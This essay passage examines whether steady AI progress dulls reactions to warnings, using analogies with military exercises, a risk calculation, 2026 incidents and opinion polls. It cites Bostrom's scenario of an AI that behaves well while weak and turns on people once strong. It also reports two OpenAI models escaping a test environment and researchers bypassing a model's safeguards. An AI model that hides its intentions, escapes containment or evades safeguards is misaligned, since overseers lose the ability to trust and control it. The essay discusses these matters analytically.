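When an army ends its annual exercise, the danger passes for another year, but a released AI model's abilities remain and people keep finding uses for them. A quiet month after a release therefore shows only that nobody has yet done anything terrible with the model. This is closer to August 1968, when the Soviet army stayed around Czechoslovakia after the Bratislava agreement, than to Egypt's manoeuvres. A company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model whose files are on thousands of other people's machines.

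Successive exercises are also roughly alike, so ten harmless ones are decent evidence about the eleventh, but AI models get stronger, so a harmless record with weak models is less evidence about a strong one. Suppose progress consists of 100 equal steps, and an observer gives even odds that one of them, nobody knows which, will make AI able to cause a disaster. The first step then has a 0.5 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. After 60 harmless steps, the observer should lower the chance that a dangerous step exists from 50 to 29 per cent. But that 29 per cent is spread over 40 steps instead of 100, so the chance that the next step is the dangerous one rises to about 0.7 per cent.

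The observer is right to worry less about the future of AI as a whole and slightly more about the next model. Someone who remembers only the 60 false alarms will miss the increased risk from the next model. The calculation assumes that harm would show up at once. If harm takes months to appear, a record without visible harm is even weaker evidence of safety.

Companies release models to earn money, and critics issue warnings because they are worried, so any dulling that results would be mostly accidental, as it was with the postponed German attacks of 1939–1940. An AI could also cause it deliberately. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Like the careful attacker in Axelrod's model, such a system would save its reputation for an occasion that mattered, so its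 good behaviour in ordinary use would be poor evidence of how it would act later.

OpenAI's case for gradual release is strongest here, because neighbours learn little from watching a military exercise, while a release lets millions of people discover what a model does. The 2026 episodes partly support it. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic then built a filter that blocks it more than 99 per cent of the time. But users learn most about faults that appear often and do limited damage. Few will learn about a rare and disastrous misuse before it happens, and what they learn about one model may not apply to the next.

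### Signs of rising concern

Observers of AI became more vocal in 2026, whereas a desensitized audience should become quieter. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment. In September, the resignation of an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, attracted enormous attention. Fortune (2026) counted it as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023. It drew a stronger response than the earlier ones, which would be unexpected if repetition alone weakened such warnings.

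Members of Congress introduced two bills on dangerous AI in the weeks after the escape, which led to an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One would require large companies to be able to shut a model down. Yet Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that when reporters asked Altman whether the attack had come up in his meetings at the Capitol, he answered "not really". This single remark, from someone with no reason to dwell on the subject, cannot show that lawmakers had lost interest.

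Some of the remaining scepticism has nothing to do with earlier false alarms. In September Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this was "not a credible warning". Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how it would last or how it would escape the police. A more detailed warning might have persuaded him. A listener who had merely stopped paying attention would not have asked for details.

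Surveys also show concern, though they are a rough guide. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and 50 per cent in 2025. Concern stayed roughly level between 2023 and 2025 while AI progressed rapidly, which could mean that people had got used to the progress, or that nearly everyone inclined to worry already did. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Its question differed from Pew's, so it cannot show whether the level of concern has changed since 2025.

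These polls measure how people feel about AI in general, and much of that feeling concerns jobs, electricity bills and data centres. The conjecture is about how much attention people pay to each new report of what AI can do, and that attention can fall even as their dislike of AI grows every year.

Nobody seems to have measured whether steady AI progress dulls the reactions of the public, or of the officials and researchers whose response matters most. No study appears to have compared how the same people react to similar advances early and late in a long series. Levari's dot experiment could be adapted to test this. Researchers could show volunteers short reports of what AI models had done, gradually make the alarming ones more common for half the volunteers, and ask everyone which reports deserved an investigation. A shift in the answers would show that the effect can occur, but not how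 strongly it affects a regulator with a legal duty to investigate.
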